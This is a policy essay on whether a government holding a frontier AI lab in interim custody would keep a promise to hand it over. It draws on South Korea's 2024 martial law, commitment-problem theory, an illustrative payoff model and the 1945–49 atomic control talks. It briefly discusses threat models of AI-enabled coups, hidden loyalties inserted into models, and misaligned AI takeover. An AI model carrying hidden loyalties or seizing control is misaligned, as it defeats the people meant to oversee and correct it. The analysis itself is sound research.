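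Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names several officers who obstructed the operation. Helicopters carrying troops needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused at 22:46 because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose, and refused twice more. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly is located. Seven military lawyers objected to a raid on the election commission's servers.

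Other people resisted more quietly. Soldiers who reached the election commission stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes a brigade commander who kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid civilians. At 01:02 all 190 lawmakers present in the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, according to GIGA, a German research institute. Yoon withdrew the order about six hours after issuing it.

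Many people obeyed, however. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, some soldiers broke windows to get into the building, and other army corps sent troops. GBH's *One year on from martial law crisis* (2025) lists more than a dozen military commanders among the subordinates facing prosecution. Citizens also resisted, as some officers had. They stood in front of armoured vehicles, and without them the planned arrests might have succeeded before the vote, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Delury's *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* credits citizens, the legislature and the courts together. The officers' refusals mattered because they gave the Assembly time to vote, and they would have achieved much less in a country whose legislature could not or would not use that time.

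Loyal forces made a difference too. After his impeachment, Yoon stayed in his residence, guarded by hundreds of presidential security agents, and the authorities could not detain him until 15 January 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence that covered his use of those agents to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). If a few hundred people could delay a lawful arrest for weeks, an automated guard that always obeyed orders might delay it for much longer.

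If software that put the president's orders first had been managing Seoul's airspace, the helicopters might have reached the Assembly at about 23:00, when fewer lawmakers were inside. Colonel Kim refused because the request was vague, but an AI might have lacked the information to identify it as suspicious. Davidson and colleagues add that an AI's operators can feed it false information about recent events. But an AI trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more dependably than the soldiers did, because it would have no career to protect and no superior to fear. A custodian state would decide whether its AI received that training.

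A government that controlled a frontier lab would still have to buy robots and put them into service before it could replace its soldiers, and until then the soldiers could refuse orders. Civil servants might lose that power sooner, because software can replace clerks and government lawyers without new machines.

### From emergency powers to one-person rule

This case combines several scenarios from Davidson and colleagues and adds some steps. A democracy has free courts and a single frontier model. After a cyberattack on its hospitals, the legislature gives the president control of the lab for one year. She uses the model to find and repair weaknesses in power stations and banks. The work is lawful and useful, and many people could still stop her. The legislature can repeal the law, a court can enforce its limits, and the lab's researchers can resign.

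Her advisers then warn that foreign spies want the model's best cyber and planning abilities, so she lets only a dozen officials use them. Legislators get summaries. They have the votes to demand equal access, but they would have to overrule security advice soon after an attack. The dozen officials could also object, though she chose them.

Next she has the model look for foreign agents inside the country. It finds a few, along with tax errors and late filings at several opposition groups. Governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack the staff to enforce every rule. Cheap AI labour removes that limit, and she can choose whom to prosecute. Each case is sound on its own in court. A judge who looked at all the cases together could still intervene, and if human inspectors still handle the files, one of them could leak the pattern to the press.

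When an election is due, the leader's party uses the model to plan its campaign and tailor its messages, while its rivals have only weaker systems. Voters can still remove her. The electoral commission can still enforce the rules, unless it has handed its work to AI that she controls.

The party wins a large majority. Shortly before the emergency law expires, a second attack cuts power to the capital. The president blames a foreign government, and the legislature renews her powers with no end date. In Davidson and colleagues' version, the leader secretly carries out the attack. By this point, only intelligence officers who know the truth or foreign governments with their own evidence could expose the fraud.

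The courts convicted Yoon of something similar. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case to 23 years and found that he had ordered drone flights into North Korea to provoke Pyongyang and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) adds that one drone crashed and classified information leaked as a result. A leader with exclusive access to superhuman cyber capabilities might leave less evidence of such a provocation.

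In the last step, a court strikes down the renewal. The president ignores the ruling and dissolves the legislature. Soldiers and police could refuse to enforce her decision, and a general strike could paralyse the country, but only if she still depends on human soldiers and workers.

Legislators are best placed to stop the president at the beginning, when they have little reason to. Yoon announced martial law on late-night television and asked his officers to do something plainly wrong within hours. This president asks nobody to do anything so plainly wrong until very few people can stop her. She may not have planned to take so much power. Davidson and colleagues think that, in the most plausible scenarios, the leader at first wants much less. Some leaders may sincerely believe that a catastrophe will follow if they give up power.

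The election is the step most open to doubt. Davidson told AXRP that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, including a Reddit experiment in which, as he recalled it, AI-written arguments ranked close to the best human ones. He expected AI to become good at political strategy later, because developers have no easy way to test a plan against a real society. The 2025 report also acknowledges that nobody knows how far AI will surpass human strategists. If its advantage is small, the voters may well remove her, though a president who already had an obedient robot army would not need a clever strategy.

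### Coups, erosion and domination abroad

The president in this case first weakens the checks on her power and then stages a coup. Writers on AI often group these two harms with the domination of other countries and call all three "power concentration", but each can occur without the others.

| Harm | What the government or its leader does | Who loses power | Who is best placed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
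| Coup | Seizes power illegally, usually at a recognisable moment | Legislators, judges and voters at home | Soldiers, police and officials who refuse |
| Erosion of checks | Weakens courts, legislature and press over years, often by legal means | The same people, more gradually | Judges, journalists and voters |
| Domination of other countries | Uses its lead in AI to dictate terms abroad | Foreign governments and their citizens | States with comparable AI, weapons or supplies that the leader needs |

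Davidson and colleagues cite data showing more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in established democracies. Davidson is more worried about the route taken by Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades. Its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power, so the coup has no exact date, but by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian.

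AI could speed up the erosion of democratic accountability even if the leader never used it against an opponent. Governments that depend on oil revenue often become less accountable because they do not need their citizens' taxes. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if a state can raise huge sums by taxing AI projects. A custodian state that owned part of its lab would receive income even more directly, and it would lose less if its citizens stopped working or paying tax.

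A government with superintelligence could dominate other countries even if its own country remained a democracy. It could stop them from developing powerful AI, build weapons as important as nuclear arms, or sustain much faster economic growth than everyone else. Voters might approve, and a legislature strong enough to prevent a president from ruling by decree might still vote to keep foreign states from building rival systems. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI would compound the harm, because its leaders could gain control over much of the rest of the world as well as their own country.

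A handover most directly addresses the risk of one country dominating others, since it gives other states a share of the decisions. It does much less to prevent a coup or the erosion of checks on power while the government controls the lab, because a government that no longer obeys its own courts is unlikely to keep a promise to other countries.

Davidson and colleagues judge the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high", though they give no number, and think that countermeasures begun in time could make it very low. In the interview, Davidson tentatively ranked such coups second in importance among AI risks, behind a takeover by AI itself and ahead of terrorist attacks with AI-designed bioweapons, though he had not compared them in depth. These are the opinions of researchers who study the danger, and they depend on other opinions, such as how likely misaligned AI is to cause doom. Hadshar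 and Davidson put that chance below 10%, and said that many others would put it higher. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more political risk in return for a safer project.

### Does custody only move power to elected officials?

Defenders of state control can reply with an argument from legitimacy. Governments already have armies, police forces and spies, so custody might only move power from unelected executives to officials the public can remove. Parts of the coup report support this reply. Executives have exclusive access to their models from the start, and they are the people most likely to insert a hidden loyalty. In another scenario from the report, a company automates its whole workforce and earns trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders its robots to build an army of small drones.

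The reply is strongest when different officials control the lab and command the army, when legislators and judges can see what the AI is doing, and when other labs are still running or outsiders have models nearly as good. It is also stronger if the public has a realistic chance to remove the government while custody lasts. In a parliamentary system, legislators can usually dismiss a prime minister with a single vote. Removing a president takes longer, and an intelligence explosion could change a great deal in the meantime. South Korea's Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days after he declared martial law, with the help of at least a dozen members of his own party, but the Constitutional Court did not remove him until April, four months after the declaration.

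Without these conditions, custody concentrates power as well as moving it. A company with the most advanced AI has no army, and a government that needs that AI for its army must get it from someone else, so each can refuse the other. Custody puts the AI and the army under one leader. A president could then openly seek control of military robots by telling the public that the commander-in-chief ought to command them. A chief executive who wanted the robots to obey him would have to deceive the generals and every later auditor for as long as anyone kept a copy of the model.

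Accountability also depends partly on a government's need for other people's cooperation. Officials obey court orders because subordinates, soldiers and taxpayers might desert them if they did not. AI that can replace those people weakens the restraint that is supposed to make government control safe. An American president in 2026 still needs them, so accountability is a fairly convincing safeguard for a short period of custody over models that cannot yet do most jobs, but it becomes less convincing as the models improve.

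In a state without free elections, government custody moves control of a lab from unelected executives to rulers the public cannot remove. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia face a very large risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, because their leaders are already at least halfway there. He added that in China this might only cement the existing system. Custody of a Chinese lab might change less at first than custody of an American one, because the party already has great influence over companies. The larger change would come later, when the leadership no longer needed the cooperation of officers, officials and engineers. Even an autocrat has to keep some of these people satisfied, and without independent courts they may be the only people able to restrain him.

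## Why the promised handover may fail

A government can promise in good faith to hand over a lab and still have strong reasons to keep it when the date arrives. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. The problem has little to do with the leader's character and arises when a promise falls due after its maker has become much stronger and nobody else can enforce it. Temporary control of a lab fits that description if AI gives the controlling government a growing advantage over everyone else.

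### Promises from a rising power

War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should always leave both better off than a war would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that two rational governments can still fail to settle, even if each knows the other's strength and aims perfectly, because no higher authority will hold them to the terms.

His main case is a rising state, A, that faces a declining state, B. A would like to promise that it will make only modest demands in future, since that might persuade B not to attack now. But once A is stronger it can demand more, and B will have to give way. B can foresee this. In Fearon's model, B attacks at once if

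δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, c is B's cost of fighting, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the two states care about the future. B attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In interim custody, the custodian is the rising state, A, and the later peace is one in which other countries never get the share of control they expected.

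A promised handover is more likely to fail when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A frontier lab may be a far more valuable source of power than those islands. Countries that agree to leave it with one government for now weaken their position in every later negotiation about it.

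Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. In each case the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power. In one version of his model, war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over, and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both sides are patient, B prefers to fight now when

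Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points is enough to lead to war. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. This gives some hope that nuclear-armed states would not go to war over a broken promise about AI, but it also means the custodian could break the promise without much fear of war.

Powell's analysis also gives a reason to distrust a handover made in stages. A temporarily weak state may have to promise a long series of concessions to satisfy a stronger one, and it will stop making them once it is strong enough. If a custodian offers other governments its safety reports this year, access to its models next year, and a vote on the model specification the year after, it leaves the most valuable concession for last, when it will have the least reason to make it.

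A similar problem occurs inside countries. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why rich elites in the nineteenth century gave poor people the vote when they could have offered them money. They argue that the elites feared revolution, and the poor knew that any payments would stop when the danger passed. The vote was a more lasting concession. In their model, if the poor can frequently threaten a revolution, the elite has to keep paying, so its promises are credible and it can keep its monopoly on power. If the poor can rarely threaten one, only a transfer of power will satisfy them.

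Other countries may have strong leverage over a custodian for only a few years. If so, they should ask for a share of control while they can still insist on it, rather than rely on promises of future profits, medicines or access to models. The comparison with voting rights is imperfect because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back, whereas a custodian that keeps a copy of the model weights can resume sole control whenever it likes.

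Other countries may not be able to pay the custodian to give up its lab, because such deals tend to fail whichever side ends up with the power. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains that rulers who keep their power cannot bind themselves to use it as agreed, while rulers who give it up cannot make anyone pay them afterwards. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described the same problem in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu shared that year. A custodian that gave up its lab in return for half the profits would have to trust the new owners to keep paying.

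Reputation gives a government some reason to keep its promise, because states deal with one another for decades and a government that breaks one promise will find it harder to make others. But Fearon points out that repeated dealings do not protect a party that its rival can eliminate for good, because the eliminated party cannot retaliate. A custodian that expects to dominate every other state for the foreseeable future has much less reason to worry about its reputation than one with an ordinary technological lead.

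### When the first project becomes a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how a project's governing board could come to control its AI. If developers can make AI do what they intend, someone has to decide what the model specification requires, what to do when its wording is unclear, and when to amend it. The board is the most obvious candidate, and it would then control both the project's current AI and the systems that AI goes on to build.

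A large intelligence explosion could give the board more power than any government has today. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly raise its own army, and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Unless somebody restrained the project early, its board would in practice become a world government, though nobody had set out to create one. The board would then decide whether other countries got any power back.

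Whether the project could refuse the handover depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can go without outside help. A private company is less likely to be able to refuse, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it, and can seize it. A national project faces no stronger authority at home. Its remaining rivals are other states, which might obtain the model weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

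Such threats from outside would work less well against a coalition than against a single government, because a coalition could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies. Forethought still prefers a coalition, since its members can oppose one another from within. It calls its examples speculative and says that competitors might instead catch up soon, or that misaligned AI might take over, leaving nobody able to hand over anything.

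In a 2024 study for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson noted that a national project could have checks and balances, but they had found no plan that explained what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. A promise to transfer the project to other countries is another such check, and the project might ignore it too.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Keeping control is worth V − qL to the custodian. V is the value of control, q is the chance that others punish a refusal, and L is the loss if they do. Transferring control is worth sV + B. Here s is the share of the value that the custodian keeps after the transfer, and B is the direct benefit of keeping its promise, such as shared costs or the goodwill of allies. The custodian transfers control if

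qL + B ≥ (1 − s)V

The left side is what the custodian loses by refusing, and the right side is what it gives up by transferring. Suppose the custodian would keep half the value (s = 0.5), would lose 120 if punished, and values keeping the promise at 10.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control, V | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of punishment, q | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loss from refusing, qL + B | 82 | 22 |
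| Loss from transferring, (1 − s)V | 50 | 200 |
| Total value of keeping control | 28 | 388 |
| Total value of transferring it | 60 | 210 |
| Choice | Transfers | Keeps control |

The same government, with the same preferences, keeps its promise in the early period and breaks it in the later one, because better models have made the lab more valuable and the government harder to punish. Either change alone would have been enough to make it keep the lab. If only the lab's value rises, the government weighs an expected punishment of 82 against a lab worth 200. If only the chance of punishment falls, it weighs an expected punishment of 22 against a lab worth 50.

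Once V passes 260, even certain punishment will not persuade the government to hand over control. In the later period, it would agree to a transfer only if it could keep at least 94.5% of the value, which would make the handover largely nominal. A plan that sets the handover "after AGI" may therefore schedule it for when the government is least willing to agree.

### What could make the promise hold

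The model assumes that four times as much power is worth four times as much to the government that has it. That may be wrong, because a country that is already rich and safe might gain little from further dominance. If value instead rises with the square root of power, four times the power is worth only twice as much. The later lab is then worth 200 to the custodian and half of its power is worth about 141, so the custodian loses only about 59 by transferring it. It still refuses if the chance of punishment is 10%, but would agree to transfer the lab if the chance were about 41%.

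A frightened government might see any foreign share of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and keep control of the lab more for safety than for gain.

The government's leader may also want something different from what the country needs. Powell describes a faction that starts a war because winning would help it stay in office, even though a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. A president who relied on the lab to stay in power might likewise keep it even if a handover would benefit most citizens.

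Voters and courts could punish a government that refused to hand over the lab. Fearon lists domestic political punishment among the ways governments make their statements believable, since a leader who will suffer at home for breaking his word has more reason to keep it. In the United States, a court could enforce a statute that required the transfer, and Congress could cut off the lab's funding. In the model, however, even if the chance of punishment in the later period is restored to 60%, the incentive to hand over the lab is only 82, against 200 for keeping it. The penalty would also have to rise from 120 to about 317 to close the gap.

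Voters might even oppose the handover. A president who gave foreigners a share of the country's most valuable technology could lose an election for it, in which case B would be negative. The Chinese leadership does not face such elections, so it would be freer both to keep its promise and to break it. Foreign governments would have to rely on their own leverage and on how much Beijing valued its reputation.

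The problem is smaller if AI gives nobody a decisive lead. A LawAI commentary argues that nuclear deterrence matters more than AGI, because the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and the world is in grave danger whoever wins if it does not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The paper also cites others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

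A lead might also grow too slowly to become decisive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that if progress is gradual, losing states can see the result coming and intervene, while the technology spreads across borders. The custodian would then probably keep its promise, or the promise would matter much less. But a decisive lead is one of the main reasons people give for government control.

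### How quickly could the balance shift?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shortened quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. For a handover, the years just after AGI arrives matter more than the date it arrives. More than half of the experts surveyed gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely unless people agree to slow AI down.

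Sceptics such as Fearon reply that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything, which would limit how fast an economy could grow. AI might then spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, and Katzke and Futerman think other states could probably keep up with the leader if it did. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a change on the scale of electricity or the internet than to expect an intelligence explosion. A custodian with that view would value control less and might find a handover easier to accept.

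Both sides could be right about the models and still expect very different things from interim custody. If an intelligence explosion began soon after a government took control of the lab, it might still hold the lab throughout the most dangerous period, before voters could remove it. If procurement and production limited the speed of change, the value of control would grow over many years. Rivals could catch up, courts could hear cases, and two years of custody might end before anything drastic had happened.

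Slow adaptation is less reassuring for hacking than for industry or medicine. A factory or hospital has to reorganise before it gets much out of AI, but a small government team could use AI to break into foreign computers without waiting for the rest of the economy. Developers can also test an AI's hacking more easily than its diplomacy or military strategy, since an attack either works or fails. The custodian might therefore become hard to punish before its lab had transformed much else. In the model, being hard to punish is enough on its own to make the custodian keep control.

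### Why rivals may not wait

Other governments can make the same calculation as the custodian. If they expect it to break its promise, they have a reason to act while they are still strong enough to affect the outcome. They could steal the weights, sabotage the project, cut off its supply of chips, or start crash programmes of their own. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

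Katzke and Futerman start from two beliefs that make a race attractive, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. On those assumptions, an American project is at risk whether or not its security is good. China can keep up by stealing the research if spies can get in, and may attack before the project succeeds if they can't. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Strong security could make a strike easier, because it tends to concentrate the project in a few places.

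Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a project could avoid this trap and find none convincing. China might fail to grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but large data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers are hard to conceal. Or China might see no need to attack because it thinks it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

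In one war game, states that had fallen behind regularly took direct military action. Its designers explained that, without a treaty to protect other countries' autonomy afterwards, those states could see the winner's AI as a threat to their existence. A handover agreement might therefore prevent an attack, but only if those states believed it would be kept.

Stealing the model weights is probably the least dramatic way China could respond. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, and they conclude that centralisation would protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China. They also mention that China could slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Their best guess is that the race would intensify, though they are unsure. If China lacked the compute to respond, the American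 lead might grow and leave more room for caution.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) predicts that states will use sabotage to disable any AI project that threatens them, because a rival close to superintelligence is a danger whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it. The paper expects fear of sabotage to deter everyone from attempting such a project. It calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It considers extreme escalation the typical outcome of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

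If MAIM worked, it could also help to enforce a handover. If rivals could cripple the custodian's project at any time, the custodian would never gain a decisive lead, and it would still face a high chance of punishment if it broke its promise. But the threat of sabotage has to remain believable as the project improves its defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

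Rendall and colleagues, who include both of those critics, also doubt that states would act in time. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over something that looks harmless. But they add that leaders might take that risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A custodian could therefore face little pressure for years, then come under intense pressure within weeks.

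Uncertainty makes this period more dangerous. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments can look at the same project and disagree about who is ahead. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are likely to miscalculate. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners. Postponing a handover prolongs the ambiguity, and a custodian that rushes to finish its work first increases the risk of an accident.

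None of this makes a race inevitable. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather refrain if it believed the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state does better to refrain if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But a leader who valued winning alone more than mutual restraint would conclude that racing was better.

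Agreeing not to build superintelligence is also easier than agreeing to share it afterwards, because neither side gains power over the other while a moratorium lasts, whereas interim custody gives one side that power. Inspectors could report that a custodian was training a new model, but they could not force the custodian to give it up.

### What allies can threaten

Friendly countries have weaker motives to attack a custodian, but some control things it needs. MacAskill lists their options in his proposal for an international project, published by Forethought. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could stop supplying the United States, or offer to supply China. Others could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. A group of democracies could start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", or buy as many chips as possible and refuse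 to use them outside an international project.

MacAskill admits that many of these demands are far outside what governments would consider today. He thinks they would become more plausible if leaders saw that superintelligence was close and that they might lose all power. The threats might also succeed without being very believable, because his proposal asks little of the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions by itself.

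Allies are likely to have the most leverage at the start, while the custodian still needs foreign machines to build its next data centre. An embargo would hurt much less once the custodian has stockpiled chips or learned, with the help of its AI, to make its own. Allies therefore have to decide whether to use their strongest threat before they know whether the custodian will keep its promise. If they cut off supplies too early, they may disrupt a handover that the custodian intended to carry out and give it a good excuse to back out. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, since the United States could otherwise bargain with each of them separately.

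The custodian could reassure its rivals and allies by giving up some of its advantage early. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, because this makes others less eager to attack. Under a practice known as compensation, European powers that gained territory once let their rivals make gains too. The custodian could do something similar by sharing compute and control of the weights at the start. Split encryption keys and other binding devices could make this sharing harder to reverse.

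### Quieter ways to fail

A government can break its promise to hand over the lab without saying so, by delaying for reasons that sound sensible and may even be true.

| What goes wrong | What the custodian can say | What it still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Circumstances have changed | Everything |
| Moving criteria | The models are not ready, or not yet safe to share | Everything, until it decides otherwise |
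| No agreed recipient | There is nobody to hand the lab to | Everything, while talks continue |
| Change of government | A previous leader made the promise | Everything, if the new leader wishes |
| Transfer of title only | The lab now belongs to the world | The weights, the compute and the staff |

Criteria for readiness are easy to change because nobody can measure readiness well. If the handover is due when AI reaches AGI, the custodian can delay it by pointing to some task that people still do better or more cheaply. MacAskill's draft treaty would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AI had reached AGI. It also requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The fixed date would prevent endless delay, but it would come too late if the custodian gained a decisive lead well before 2045.

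Safety is an even more convincing reason for delay, because the concern may be valid. Hastings-Woodhouse advises a government project to keep assessing whether it can control its AI and to stay flexible enough to change course. This is sound advice for avoiding a catastrophe, but the same flexibility would let the government postpone the handover every year by saying the models were too dangerous to share. Foreign governments could not tell caution from stalling unless their own experts could examine the models.

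A lack of agreed recipients could delay the handover for just as long. MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join, and he would admit China only as a non-founding member because he presumes that the United States would accept nothing more. India, Brazil and all African countries would have to apply or settle for the benefits open to non-members. Each of these choices could take years to negotiate. If the talks begin only after custody does, the custodian loses nothing from a deadlock and can prolong it by offering some candidates early access in return for their support.

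A new government can abandon a promise that the previous one intended to keep. Powell cites the fact that one Congress cannot bind another as an example of the commitment problem. An American candidate could campaign against the handover, win, and fairly claim that voters had rejected it. A new president might also honour a promise that the old one would have broken. China's leaders change less often, but they can abandon a policy without an election or a public debate.

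The handover would achieve little if the custodian transferred the company's shares but kept the means to run its models. If the data centres remained on its territory, the custodian could seize them later, a danger MacAskill tries to guard against. Even a full copy of the weights might be out of date within months if the custodian kept its researchers and most of its compute. The international body would have real control only if it could run the model, change its specification and train a successor without any help from the custodian.

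## What past interim arrangements did

Governments have promised before to hold something valuable for a time and then pass it on. The United States made such promises about the atomic bomb, the first global satellite network, the internet's naming system and its own railways. It completed all of these transfers except that of the atomic bomb. South Africa accepted a similar duty over the territory that is now Namibia, which became independent only in 1990, after more than twenty years of war.

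### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

President Franklin Roosevelt's administration hid the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, in army budgets that most legislators approved without knowing about the project. It cost about $2 billion. A few congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944 and agreed to keep funding it. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, dropped an inquiry into the project's plants in 1943 because Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

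Secrecy also weakened a promise to an ally. Britain had moved its experts into the American project as a junior partner. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it. Congress did not know this when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which put atomic energy under a civilian commission and cut off the exchange of atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. The Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later said he had not known of the wartime agreement. Truman did know of it, but he signed the Act on 1 August 1946. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

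Britain had no public text of Roosevelt's promise to cite and no one in Congress to defend it, and Roosevelt was dead. A custodian state's private assurances to friendly governments about a frontier lab would have the same weakness.

While Congress was cutting off Britain, the administration was offering to give up the atomic monopoly. It had some reason to bargain early, because Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that the United States and Britain would stay ahead for three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first took a harder line towards Moscow. He accepted a cooperative plan in December 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*,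 a study of lessons from these years for governing AI.

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was the most detailed American plan. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee behind it and sent it to Byrnes on 17 March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it. They thought inspections alone would not be enough. The report proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. Countries could still run ordinary power stations under its licence. The United States would transfer its bombs, materials and plants in phases, and would continue its own atomic work at least until the authority existed.

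To make such a transfer real, the consultants wanted the authority to do its own research, including on weapons, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains. They also wanted to spread its plants among several countries, so that no member would be left defenceless if the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil. A multilateral AI body would likewise need its own experts and computing sites that no single host could take back. The plan was technically flawed, however, because it relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, which scientists then wrongly believed was possible.

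### Controls first or disarmament first?

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed as the US representative, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to remove the Security Council veto from atomic matters, so that Moscow could not block a penalty. His version also returned mining and refining to private industry. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

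Both plans would have ended in a world without national atomic weapons, but they put the steps in opposite orders. Baruch wanted controls first, starting with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information while the United States still had all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw partway through. Gromyko wanted disarmament first. The United States would have destroyed its only atomic advantage within months and then had to trust the Soviet Union to cooperate with later controls.

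Each government feared that the other would stop cooperating after receiving what it wanted, which is another form of the commitment problem. American officials had briefly considered a way to reduce this problem. The plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 kept the transfer in stages but let a later stage begin before an earlier one had finished, so both sides could have made concessions at the same time. Baruch's version did not allow this overlap. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered conceding on staged transfer. They were demobilising their army and thought they needed the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe.

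The order of the steps mattered more than the veto, though the public argument focused on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been a threat of war.

Other governments could do little to reconcile the two. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, telegraphed the secretary of state a Soviet press account that listed Britain, Canada, Australia, China, Brazil and Mexico as supporting Baruch's proposals at the meeting where Gromyko presented his (Smith, 1946). At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which everyone understood as a veto.

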